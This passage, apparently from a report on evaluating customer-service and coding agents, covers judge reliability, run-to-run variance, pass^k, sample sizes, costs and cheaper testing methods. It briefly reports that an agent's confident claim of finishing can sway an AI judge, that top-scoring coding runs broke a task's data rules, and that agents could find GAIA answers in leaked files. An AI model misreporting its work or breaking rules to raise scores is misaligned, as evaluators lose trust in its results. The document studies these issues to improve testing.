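A firm can remove the most obvious cues by leaving out earlier reviewers' notes, results from cheaper screening, and any label showing which version is the candidate. But it can't remove every cue. The false sentence still had about half its effect when it appeared as a message from the agent in the middle of the run, so an agent's confident report that it has finished might also sway the judge.

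#### Testing a judge with altered runs

A firm can also use the near-miss runs that test an answer key to test a judge, by comparing how often the judge flags the altered and original versions. These runs cover only the faults that the tester thought of, and real agents fail in other ways, so the firm also needs real runs that people have labeled. *ARE* (2025), which describes a Meta system for testing agents, notes this limit in its own altered runs and adds 450 labeled real ones.

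### When a code check should replace the judge

If the system's records show whether an agent met a requirement, a program should do the grading. *How Cresta Grades Its Agents* gives an example from Cresta, a company that sells customer-service agents. A loan-servicing agent was not allowed to reveal a pay-off amount before authenticating the caller. A judge reading the conversations passed 94% of them. The team then added a program that checked whether the agent had called the authentication tool, and the share passing both checks fell to 71%. The judge had inferred from the conversation that authentication had happened.

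The opposite error occurred at a health clinic, where a judge failed runs because the agent never confirmed the patient's date of birth in its messages. The agent had confirmed it through a tool, which the judge couldn't see. These accounts come from a vendor describing its own product and don't give the number of runs, but both mistakes follow directly from asking a judge about something missing from its transcript.

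Programs are well suited to checking which tools the agent called, in what order, with which values, and what changed in the database. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) shows why the steps matter as well as the result. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when runs that broke the required procedure no longer counted as successes. A judge found the violations, but a simple comparison with the list of expected actions confirmed more than 89% of the unnecessary or forbidden actions it reported. A firm could use a program instead of a judge for that check.

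*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al.) went further and changed its physics questions so that a program could grade the answers. Many answers were formulas, which an agent can write in several equivalent ways. Using a judge to compare them would have added another source of error, so the paper gave values for the variables and asked for a number. A customer-service team can do something similar by having the agent record the reason for a refund as a fixed code, so that a judge doesn't have to work it out from the conversation.

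Code checks can also be wrong. Mohammadi's rule checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types, which no rule covered. An extra rule that required the full sequence of tools caught every fault of one missed type, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. A strict rule can fail an agent for taking a different valid route, so the firm should check a new rule against labeled runs, as it would a judge.

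The rules also missed the invented promise, because none of them checked the text of the reply. A judge or a person still has to assess whether the agent promised something the policy doesn't allow, explained a refusal clearly, or noticed that the customer had misunderstood.

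## How many runs are needed for a repeatable verdict

A firm that has checked its tasks, simulated users and judge can still get a different verdict when it repeats the evaluation on an unchanged agent. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time on average, the firm has 50 tasks, and the pass mark is 77%. If the firm runs each task once, the agent might fall below the mark about a quarter of the time, and two evaluations would give opposite verdicts about 38% of the time. With five runs of each task, the verdicts would differ about 12% of the time, and with ten runs about 3%. These figures assume a typical amount of variation between runs, but a firm has to measure the variation for its own agent. If the agent's true score is exactly at the pass mark, two evaluations will disagree half the time, however many runs they use.

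### Where the variation comes from

Any part of the evaluation can change the score. To find out how much a part contributes, the firm varies that part and holds the others as still as it can:

| What varies | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own choices | Rerun the agent on working software, restored to the same state each time, with a program as the grader |
| The simulated user | Compare full reruns with reruns that all start from the same stored customer message |
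| Simulated tools | Compare full reruns with reruns that use working software or stored replies |
| The judge | Grade the same saved trajectories again |
| Hardware and time limits | Rerun the same agent with more memory or longer limits |
| Changes to a hosted model | Rerun an unchanged agent on the same tasks on different days |

The test for the simulated user is only partial, because its later messages depend on what the agent says.

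#### The agent's own choices

The best measurements of how much the agent itself contributes to variation between runs come from coding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software problems and automated tests grade the results. Each agent ran all the tasks ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in total. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token, which is a word or part of a word.) The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The evaluations had no simulated user or judge that could have caused these differences.

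Customer-service evaluations usually have fewer tasks, which makes the spread larger. If the results on each task were equally variable, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks would become 4.7 points over 50.

Runs can differ even with the temperature set to zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping affects how they round their calculations. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In one of the coding tasks, two such runs were identical for 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

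Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the agent performs. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A firm should therefore test at the temperature it uses in production and repeat runs to account for the randomness.

#### The judge and the simulated parts

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, tested its judge separately by grading the same saved trajectories three times. The standard deviations were 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Three full reruns, each with a new simulated user and a new attempt by the agent, gave 1.21 and 0.70. The judge may therefore cause much of the variation, but three repeats are too few to determine its share. An estimate of 1.21 from three repeats is compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.6 to 7.6.

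Individual grades can also be unstable even when the average is stable. In the MCP-Atlas test described earlier, the judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given identical input. If each change was equally likely to raise or lower the total score, that score would typically move by only 1.7 points. A firm that relies on individual grades, for example to find serious failures, should grade each saved trajectory several times and have a person read any that get conflicting verdicts.

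Less evidence exists on how much a simulated user or tool varies when the model behind it stays the same. The full reruns in *MM-ToolSandBox* varied the simulated user and the agent together, so they don't isolate the simulated user's variation. Switching to another model has a much larger effect, as shown by the nine-point change on τ-bench's retail tasks and the similar shifts in PayPal's scores.

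#### Hardware and time limits

Memory limits matter most for coding agents, which install software and run their own programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of the same Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, where the system killed a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

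Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, cutting infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by only 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard libraries, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit, while others write the necessary calculations themselves. A memory limit could therefore change which of two agents scores higher.

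The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It is probably smaller still for a customer-service agent, which does little computing of its own. Time limits could matter more, since a slow reply from a busy model server can end a conversation early. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day but did not measure by how much.

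#### Changes to hosted models

A company that hosts a model can change the software behind it without changing the model's name. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of their coding agents and the names of the models, but could not see which build of a model answered their requests. Their measurements of run-to-run variation therefore include the effects of any such changes, which they could not separate out. They also ran a smaller model one day and a larger one the next, so an overnight change could have contributed to the difference between the two.

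A firm can reduce this risk by alternating runs of the incumbent and the candidate during the same hours. It can also rerun the incumbent every week on a fixed set of tasks. A drop in the incumbent's score would show that something has changed, but wouldn't identify the cause.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents with the same average can behave very differently when a task is repeated. The pass^k measure from τ-bench is the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task:

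pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Because the score for a set of tasks is the average over tasks, an erratic agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same expected score as a steady agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | More than 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

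The steady agent would usually be easier to deploy. If the firm can recognize the kinds of request that the agent always fails, it can send them to human staff. The erratic agent fails one in five customers, and any customer may be among them.

A firm doesn't know p, so it estimates both measures from repeated runs. If a task succeeded in c of m runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are:

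pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

For a refund task that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any three must include a success. Cubing the observed success rate would give a pass^3 of 51%, and on average this shortcut overestimates pass^3.

Real agents tend to fall between the erratic and steady extremes. With one of the two sets of supporting code that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview averaged a 34.4% success rate. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^5 would have been only 0.5%, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely or never.

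Pass@k is useful when someone can choose the best of several attempts before using any of them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Choosing the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program than making one attempt. But ten of 312 runs had broken the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so the researchers had to reject rule-breaking attempts before choosing. A refund agent has one conversation with each customer and moves money during it, so average success and pass^k are more relevant to its release.

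### Outcome consistency and Princeton's findings

Rabanser and colleagues measure how often repeated runs of a task end the same way using outcome consistency, the average over tasks of the per-task measure introduced earlier, (2p − 1)². The erratic agent scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 and the steady agent scores 1.

The number of runs affects this score. With five runs of each task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average, because a few runs often agree by luck. Outcome consistency is therefore comparable only between agents that ran each task the same number of times. Princeton has also corrected the formula since the first version of the paper appeared in February 2026. According to Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, even if four out of five succeeded. A firm's results under the corrected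 formula are therefore not comparable with the February figures.

#### The study and the models it covers

The final version of the study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, date from early 2024. The newest are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April and May 2026. The Princeton site had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, and the findings may not hold for later models.

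The researchers ran each model five times on every task, setting the temperature to zero where they could. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the faulty ones were removed, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files. In separate runs, they reworded the requests, changed the data format, or made tool calls fail.

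Overall reliability rose only slightly over two years of model releases, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency on the site's overall leaderboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents, which succeed 75% to 80% of the time, are also the four most consistent, so the best models have improved on this measure. Part of that improvement follows from their higher accuracy, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. The least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has a consistency of 0.80, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks.

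On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. With 26 tasks, such a small increase in consistency could easily be chance.

Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which can matter if a policy requires an identity check before a refund. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Rewording a request considerably lowered some models' success, mainly on GAIA. A firm that repeats each task with the same wording would miss this weakness.

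The study used only one set of supporting code for each benchmark, so a firm's own agent could be more or less consistent than the leaderboard suggests, even if it uses one of the same models.

### How precise a score is

The precision of a score depends on two kinds of variation. Within-task variance describes how much the result changes when the agent repeats a task. Between-task variance describes how much its success rate differs from one task to another. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them prediction noise and data noise. With N tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the average score is:

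√((between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / N)

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

For any agent that averages 80%, the between-task and within-task variances add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. All of the erratic agent's variance is within tasks, and all of the steady agent's is between tasks. A more typical agent might have a between-task variance of 0.06 and a within-task variance of 0.10. With 50 tasks, its standard error is 5.7 points at one run per task and 3.7 points at ten. More runs per task can't reduce it below 3.5 points, because the firm still has only 50 tasks.

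At that stage the firm needs more tasks. Running 200 tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.8 points, which is lower than running 50 tasks ten times each gives, and takes fewer than half as many runs. The new tasks must be separate problems, because ten versions of the broken-blender request with different names and prices will tend to succeed or fail together and so add much less information.

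#### Measuring the variances

A firm can estimate both variances from a pilot in which it runs every task, say, five times:

1. For each task, multiply the success rate by the failure rate, then by K/(K − 1). The average over tasks is the within-task variance. A task with four successes in five runs contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20.
2. Calculate the variance of the success rates across tasks and subtract the within-task variance divided by K. The remainder is the between-task variance.

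*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Here it is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. When the value is near 0, extra runs of the same tasks add almost as much information as extra tasks, and when it is near 1, they add almost none. In that study, how stable the results were depended on task difficulty and model ability, so a firm should repeat the pilot after a major change to the tasks or the model.

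#### These tasks or all tasks

The standard error also depends on what the firm wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. If a firm cares only about its 50 tasks, the between-task variance drops out:

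√(within-task variance / (K × N))

This gives 4.5 points with one run and 1.4 with ten. The disagreement rates at the start of this section use these figures because the second evaluation repeats the same tasks. An evaluation can therefore give a highly repeatable verdict on 50 tasks and still leave considerable doubt about how the agent would handle other, similar requests.

GPT-5.5's accuracy and consistency on the 26 airline tasks imply that its accuracy score has a standard error of about 2 points for those tasks, but about 7 points for similar airline requests. Both figures are estimates from rounded scores and five runs per task. Even the larger figure assumes that the 26 tasks are a fair sample of such requests, which more runs can't establish.

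### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

When a firm compares a candidate with the incumbent, it should run both on the same tasks. If each agent had its own tasks, one might get more of the difficult customers. On shared tasks, most of the effect of difficulty cancels. Let D be the variance across tasks in the true difference between the agents' success rates. If the agents have the same within-task variance, the standard error of the difference in their scores is:

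√((D + 2 × within-task variance / K) / N)

Suppose D is 0.012, which is what a correlation of 0.9 between the two agents' success rates would give. For 50 tasks and the same variances as before, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per task, each agent | One agent's score | Difference, separate tasks | Difference, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
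| 5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

Testing two agents on the same tasks, rather than different ones, reduces the standard error of the comparison only a little with one run per task, because most of the error comes from chance within each task and does not cancel. With ten runs per task, using the same tasks cuts the standard error by half.

A firm has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level if the improvement is about 2.8 times the standard error. With 50 shared tasks, the smallest improvement the firm can expect to detect is about 18 points with one run per task, 9 with five and 7 with ten. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a 4-point improvement reliably, however many times the firm runs them. Detecting an improvement that small would take about 255 tasks with five runs each, or 160 with ten. These numbers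 assume correct grades, and would be higher with an imperfect judge.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a firm needs 9 complete evaluations of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those numbers apply only to the 500 tasks evaluated. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single task. They estimate that 39 to 113 runs of each would be needed to detect the differences they saw between agents. When they compared only three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

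In practice, the firm doesn't need to know D. For each task, it subtracts the incumbent's success rate from the candidate's. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by √N, is the standard error. The individual differences are also worth examining. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run, with an advantage of 0.300 on one task. Before acting on a lead like that, the firm should rerun the task and check its answer key.

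The firm should also choose the number of runs in advance and include all of them in the score. If it repeated a 50-task evaluation ten times and reported only the best result, the score would be about 7 points too high on average. Stopping as soon as the candidate is ahead causes a similar bias.

### What to record

Another team can repeat an evaluation only if it knows exactly what the first team ran. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. For an agent evaluation, the record should include:

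- **Versions:** the agent's code, the model's full name, the tools, the tasks with their starting data and answer keys, and the code that runs and scores the test.
- **Prompts:** the complete instructions for the agent, simulated user, simulated tools and judge.
- **Settings and seeds:** temperature, reasoning effort and any random seeds, for every model involved.
- **Limits:** the maximum number of turns, time limits, number of retries, number of runs at once, and both the memory guaranteed to each run and the amount at which the system kills it.
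- **Runs:** the date, time, trajectory and grade of every run, including failures.
- **Exclusions:** every task or run left out of the score, with the reason.

The record should give the settings the models actually used. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka left reasoning effort unset, and for two of their models the hosting service then used its highest level. A team that repeated the test through another service might get a different default. The record should also explain what the seed does. In the researchers' larger experiments, the seed was only a label that the code never read, so reusing it would not reproduce a run. A saved trajectory is more useful, because another team can at least grade it again.

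The version of the test code matters because a repair can change the scores. Princeton found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file stored with the task or on public websites, and it has since blocked access to both. GAIA scores from before and after the repair are not comparable.

Leaving problems out of a benchmark can change an agent's score by more than the difference between two agents. Epoch AI, a research organization, notes that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If an agent solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. A second team that ran all 500 might get a different score from an identical agent, and it could not tell why without a list of the missing problems.

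## What evaluation costs and how to make iteration cheaper

Extra tasks, repeated runs and human labels all make a verdict more reliable, and all of them cost money. A simple formula shows where it goes:

total cost = B + (C × N × K × r) + (L × h × w) + U

B is the cost of building the evaluation, and U is the cost of maintaining it. C is the number of candidates, N is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, and r is the cost of one run, including the simulated user, any simulated tools and the judge. People label L conversations, spending h hours on each at an hourly cost of w.

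A firm that runs 200 tasks 8 times each, at $0.25 a run, pays $400 to evaluate one candidate and $8,000 to evaluate 20. With the variances assumed earlier, that many runs per candidate is enough to detect an improvement of about 4 points. Rerunning the incumbent beside every candidate, to guard against changes in a hosted model, doubles the total to $16,000.

Labeling 500 conversations at 10 minutes each takes about 83 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $4,200, as much as the runs for ten candidates. Having three people label every conversation takes 250 hours and costs $12,500. Labeling 500 conversations for each of the 20 candidates would take one person 1,667 hours, so a firm that needs separate labels for each version should probably label only the incumbent and the finalists.

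Nubank's labeling was on a similar scale. Gupta and colleagues used five sets of 90 to 888 conversations, with 2,130 labels in all and three analysts for each label. At 10 minutes a judgment, that would take about 1,065 hours, although answering a single yes-or-no question probably takes less than 10 minutes.

Building and maintaining the evaluation are the hardest parts to predict. Connecting an agent to one existing benchmark can take a person-week, while AppWorld took 14 months to build. Alcobaça and colleagues found that most of the engineering effort at Nubank went into integration, where the team had to keep the tool definitions, examples, login arrangements and simulator settings in line with the live product.

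People's time is usually the largest cost of evaluating short service conversations, but for long coding or research tasks, running the agent can cost far more than labeling the results.

### Published costs

The most detailed cost figures come from Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run, at prices from September 24, 2025. The models included GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, because it would have cost about $20,000.

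Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, breaks down the leaderboard's costs by task. The last column applies the median price to the 1,600 runs in the example above:

| Benchmark | Median cost per task | Range per task | 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | $0.44 | $0.01–$3.61 | $704 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | $0.85 | $0.05–$17.14 | $1,360 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | $1.47 | $0.05–$11.33 | $2,352 |
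| SWE-bench Verified Mini (coding) | $3.26 | $0.08–$32.00 | $5,216 |

The ranges are so wide that a firm should estimate r from a pilot with its own agent. The model's price explains only part of the variation. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and supporting code cost $1,577 and another cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a $22,000 study of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold.

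Research tasks cost even more to evaluate. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Hugging Face estimates that one evaluation of an agent based on OpenAI's o1, with a single attempt at each paper, costs about $9,500, including the judge's cost. It also estimates that running the whole Princeton leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

Newer cost figures for coding benchmarks are also high. *EarlyEval* (September 2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified with a recent model costs several hundred dollars. A pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, whose problems include images, cost more than $1,000 for two of three leading models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, ran each model only once, following an earlier benchmark whose runs cost up to thousands of dollars per model.

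These figures date quickly as prices fall and runs get longer. By September 2025, o3 cost 80% less than at its release. But *OSWorld-Pro* allows 250 turns, up from 100 in its predecessor, because its tasks are longer. On six of the nine Princeton benchmarks, agents that used more tokens also tended to be more accurate. A lower price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a cheaper evaluation.

### Testing in stages

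A firm can give every candidate a small test and run the full test only on those that do well. In the example, a first stage of 50 tasks with two runs each costs $25 per candidate, or $500 for all 20. If five go on to the full test, the total is $2,500 instead of $8,000, excluding the incumbent's runs.

This first stage can drop a good candidate by chance. With the same variances as before, the difference between two agents' scores has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so a candidate that is truly 4 points better than the incumbent would score below it about 20% of the time. If the firm drops only candidates that score more than 5 points below the incumbent, it would drop that candidate about 3% of the time and still eliminate about 85% of candidates that are truly 10 points worse.

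The firm should also leave the first-stage scores out of the final result. If all 20 candidates were equally good, the best first-stage score would be about 6 points too high on average, because it was the luckiest of 20. Scoring the finalists only on new runs removes this bias.

### Stopping early

A firm can stop a comparison once the answer is clear, but it can't rely on an ordinary significance test if it checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good. If it tests two identical agents after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it will find a false difference about 19% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) describes anytime-valid methods, which keep the error rate within its stated limit no matter when the tester stops.

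One family of these methods treats the test as a series of bets. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several by how soon they stop. A simple version for a release might work like this:

1. Start with a score of 1. Pick a task at random and run both agents on it once.
2. If only the candidate succeeds, multiply the score by 1.25. If only the incumbent succeeds, multiply it by 0.75. Otherwise, leave it alone.
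3. Pick another task at random and repeat. Stop and declare the candidate better if the score reaches 20.

If the candidate is no better, the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The firm can therefore check the score after every pair of runs.

Suppose all tasks are equally hard and the incumbent succeeds 70% of the time. A candidate that succeeds 90% of the time would need about 80 pairs on average, which cost $40, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would need about 230, or $115. Small improvements save much less. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 84% would take more than 1,100 pairs, even if the firm adjusted the size of the bets for it. The firm also needs to set a maximum number of pairs, because a candidate that is no better will usually never reach 20.

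Stopping a test when the result looks good tends to exaggerate the improvement. To estimate its actual size, the firm needs more runs or an interval that accounts for early stopping. Stopping after 80 pairs also leaves too few runs to estimate how often rare, serious failures occur.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that stops testing once the estimated score is precise enough. Its conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule, but they require tasks in random order and a model that stays the same throughout. The betting method limits how often a firm will approve a worse candidate over many tests, which the Bayesian method does not do by itself. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the betting method so that testers can choose new cases in response to earlier failures.

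#### Cutting individual runs short

*EarlyEval* saves money by predicting a run's outcome and stopping the run before the agent finishes. On three benchmarks, it cut steps and tokens substantially while largely preserving each agent's success rate and the rankings. The tests included agents that the predictor had not been trained on, as a firm evaluating a new candidate would need. But the benchmarks involved coding and tool use, and a refund agent can do everything correctly until it issues the refund twice in the last step. A firm that cares about such errors has to let the run finish.

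A spending limit is a cruder way to reduce evaluation costs. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) asked coding agents to write and update software tests, with a budget of about $3 a task. When it counted every task that cost more than $1 as a failure, Claude Code's success rate at writing tests with Opus 4.7 fell from 70.6% to 44.2%. With the same model in SWE-Agent, the rate fell from 59.5% to 18.8%. Success rates fell much less for agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the limit changed how the agents compared as well as their scores. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns of the same problem in safety testing, where raising the limits changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A limit is reasonable if the agent will have the same one in production.

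### Choosing fewer tasks

Tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails do little to distinguish agents. Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks with pass rates of 30% to 70% in earlier attempts. It draws on educational testing theory, in which a task's information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and is highest when p is one half.

This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven benchmarks. On the τ-bench airline tasks it kept 28 of 50, and the resulting ranking of agents had an average correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from all 50. Random subsets of about the same size averaged 0.86 and fell as low as 0.71. The subsets predicted scores less accurately than rankings. When Ndzomga tested the selection methods on agents with unfamiliar supporting code, the best method for each benchmark explained only 65% of the variation in full scores on average, but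 it ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly.

A release decision is a difficult case for this method. The agents on a public leaderboard differ widely, while a candidate and its incumbent may be only a few points apart. The pairs that the method orders wrongly are presumably the close ones. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that most such methods rely on results from distinct language models. It instead tests ways to save on evaluating successive versions of one production agent, which is much closer to a firm's situation.

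Dropping the easy tasks also removes most of the regression tests. If an update stops the agent from handling simple refunds, a test set of only moderately difficult tasks may not show it. The firm should keep its regression and safety tasks whatever their pass rates, and use the smaller set only to compare candidates during development.

When conversations are cheap, the savings may not justify the initial cost of selecting tasks. On the airline tasks, the method saves about $10 per agent, but it first needs results from five to ten agents on all the tasks. Ten full passes at the median price cost about $220. A firm that paid for those passes solely to select tasks would need more than 20 later evaluations to recover the cost. The firm also has to select new tasks after a large jump in agents' ability, because moderately difficult tasks become easy.

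Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing needed for older, single-question tests of models by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same rankings. For agent tests, it puts the limit at a factor of 2 to 3.5.

### Using a cheaper judge

Using o3-mini instead of o1 as the judge cuts the cost of grading one PaperBench attempt from about $830 to $66. The agent's own work on the attempt costs $400.

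Switching to a cheaper judge can easily raise the total cost in customer service. Suppose the judge accounts for $0.05 of a $0.25 run and has a net detection rate of 0.8. A replacement with a rate of 0.6 shrinks the measured differences between agents further, so the firm needs about (0.8/0.6)², or 1.8, times as many runs for the same precision. Even if the new judge were free, the runs would cost 1.8 × $0.20 = $0.36 for every $0.25 the firm spends now. On PaperBench, the switch to o3-mini would save money as long as it required less than about 2.6 times as many runs.

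Grading each trajectory once instead of several times could also save money. *OSWorld-Pro* did this after finding that its judges' average accuracy scores differed by no more than 0.6% across three runs. That check is sensible for an average score, but it doesn't show whether individual verdicts stay the same between runs.

### Reusing the start of a conversation

Repeated runs of a service task often begin the same way, with a greeting, an identity check and a few lookups. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, describe DIVERT, a method from IBM that reuses these openings:

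1. Run several full conversations for each task. Before every user message, save the conversation, the database, and the states of the agent and the simulated user.
2. Have a language model read one trajectory and pick the user message that, if changed, would most alter what the agent does next.
3. Have a model write three alternative messages that fit the customer's goal, and keep the one least similar to the original.
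4. Restore the saved state, insert the new message, and let the conversation run to its end. The new trajectory can then be branched in turn.

In one airline task, the customer wanted to cancel a reservation but had no proof of insurance, and the agent correctly declined. DIVERT went back to that point and had the customer supply an insurance confirmation number. The agent then canceled the reservation, although the airline's records showed no insurance.

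On the airline tasks, a branch used an average of 3,273 agent tokens, 19.6% fewer than the 4,069 used by a full conversation. The net saving was about 930 tokens, or 16% of a full conversation, after adding the tokens saved on the simulated user and subtracting those used to create the branch.

Nakash and colleagues also compared ways of spending a budget of 12 conversations per task. These are averages over airline, retail and telecom tasks, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the agent:

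| Conversations per task | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, 4 branches with ordinary user messages | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 full, 4 branches with rewritten messages | 15.8 | 80 |
| 8 full, 4 branches with the most different message | 16.2 | 81 |

DIVERT found 19% more failures per token but found failures in only three more tasks. Branching alone found failures in fewer tasks than full conversations did, so the wider coverage came from the rewritten messages.

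The saving in dollars is less certain. Nakash and colleagues estimate $222 with GPT-5 and $556 with Claude Opus for all 278 tasks, with 10 full conversations and 12 branches each. They count only output tokens, but providers also charge for input, and an agent rereads the conversation at every step. A branch skips the early steps, which have the least to reread, so it may save a smaller share of the total bill than of the output charges. Discounts for repeated input could offset some of this.

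#### Whether branching gives an unbiased success rate

DIVERT's branches give a biased estimate of the agent's success rate. The method chooses when to branch and what the customer says for the effect on the agent, regardless of how often customers would say it. Averaging branches with full conversations therefore gives unusual customers too much weight.

The bias may have been small in this experiment. The published airline totals imply that about 117 of 200 full conversations (59%) failed, compared with 63 of 100 branches. That gap could be due to chance, and it could be much larger with another agent.

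Some branches may also have changed the customer's goal. A judge that assessed one message at a time classified 25% of the rewritten messages as not pursuing the task's purpose, compared with 28% of the original messages. The rewriting therefore did not make this worse, but a firm should still read the failed branches before attributing the failures to the agent.

Branching can be unbiased if the firm fixes the branching point in advance, such as the third user message, and lets the simulated user reply as it normally would. The continuation is then another sample of what could have happened from that point. Choosing the point after reading the whole conversation, as DIVERT does, can introduce bias even if the simulated user replies normally, because the choice may depend on how the conversation ended.

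Even an unbiased branch may be poor value for estimating a success rate. A branch shares its opening with the original run, so the two tend to succeed or fail together. If a branch costs 80% as much as a full run, a full run plus a branch costs 10% less than two full runs. But a correlation of 0.1 between the two outcomes raises the variance of their average by 10% compared with independent runs, so the saving is worthwhile only if the correlation is below about 0.11. Branching later saves more but also makes the outcomes more alike. It seems best to estimate the success rate from full runs alone and use DIVERT to search for failures.

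### Nubank's claim of 4.8 times faster iteration

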